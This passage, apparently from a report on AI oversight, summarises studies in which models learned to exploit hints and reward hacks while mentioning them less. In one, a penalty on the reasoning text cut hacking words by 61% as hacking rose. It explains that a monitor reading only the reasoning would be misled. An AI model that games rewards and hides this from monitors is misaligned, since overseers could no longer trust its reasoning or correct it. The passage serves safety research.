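Training can change how often a model mentions shortcuts without making it use fewer shortcuts. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for exploiting hints during reinforcement learning, it learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Ordinary training had a similar effect in Jia and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

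Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training acted on the reasoning itself. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

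| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in how often the model discussed them.

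If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. A developer monitoring only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.
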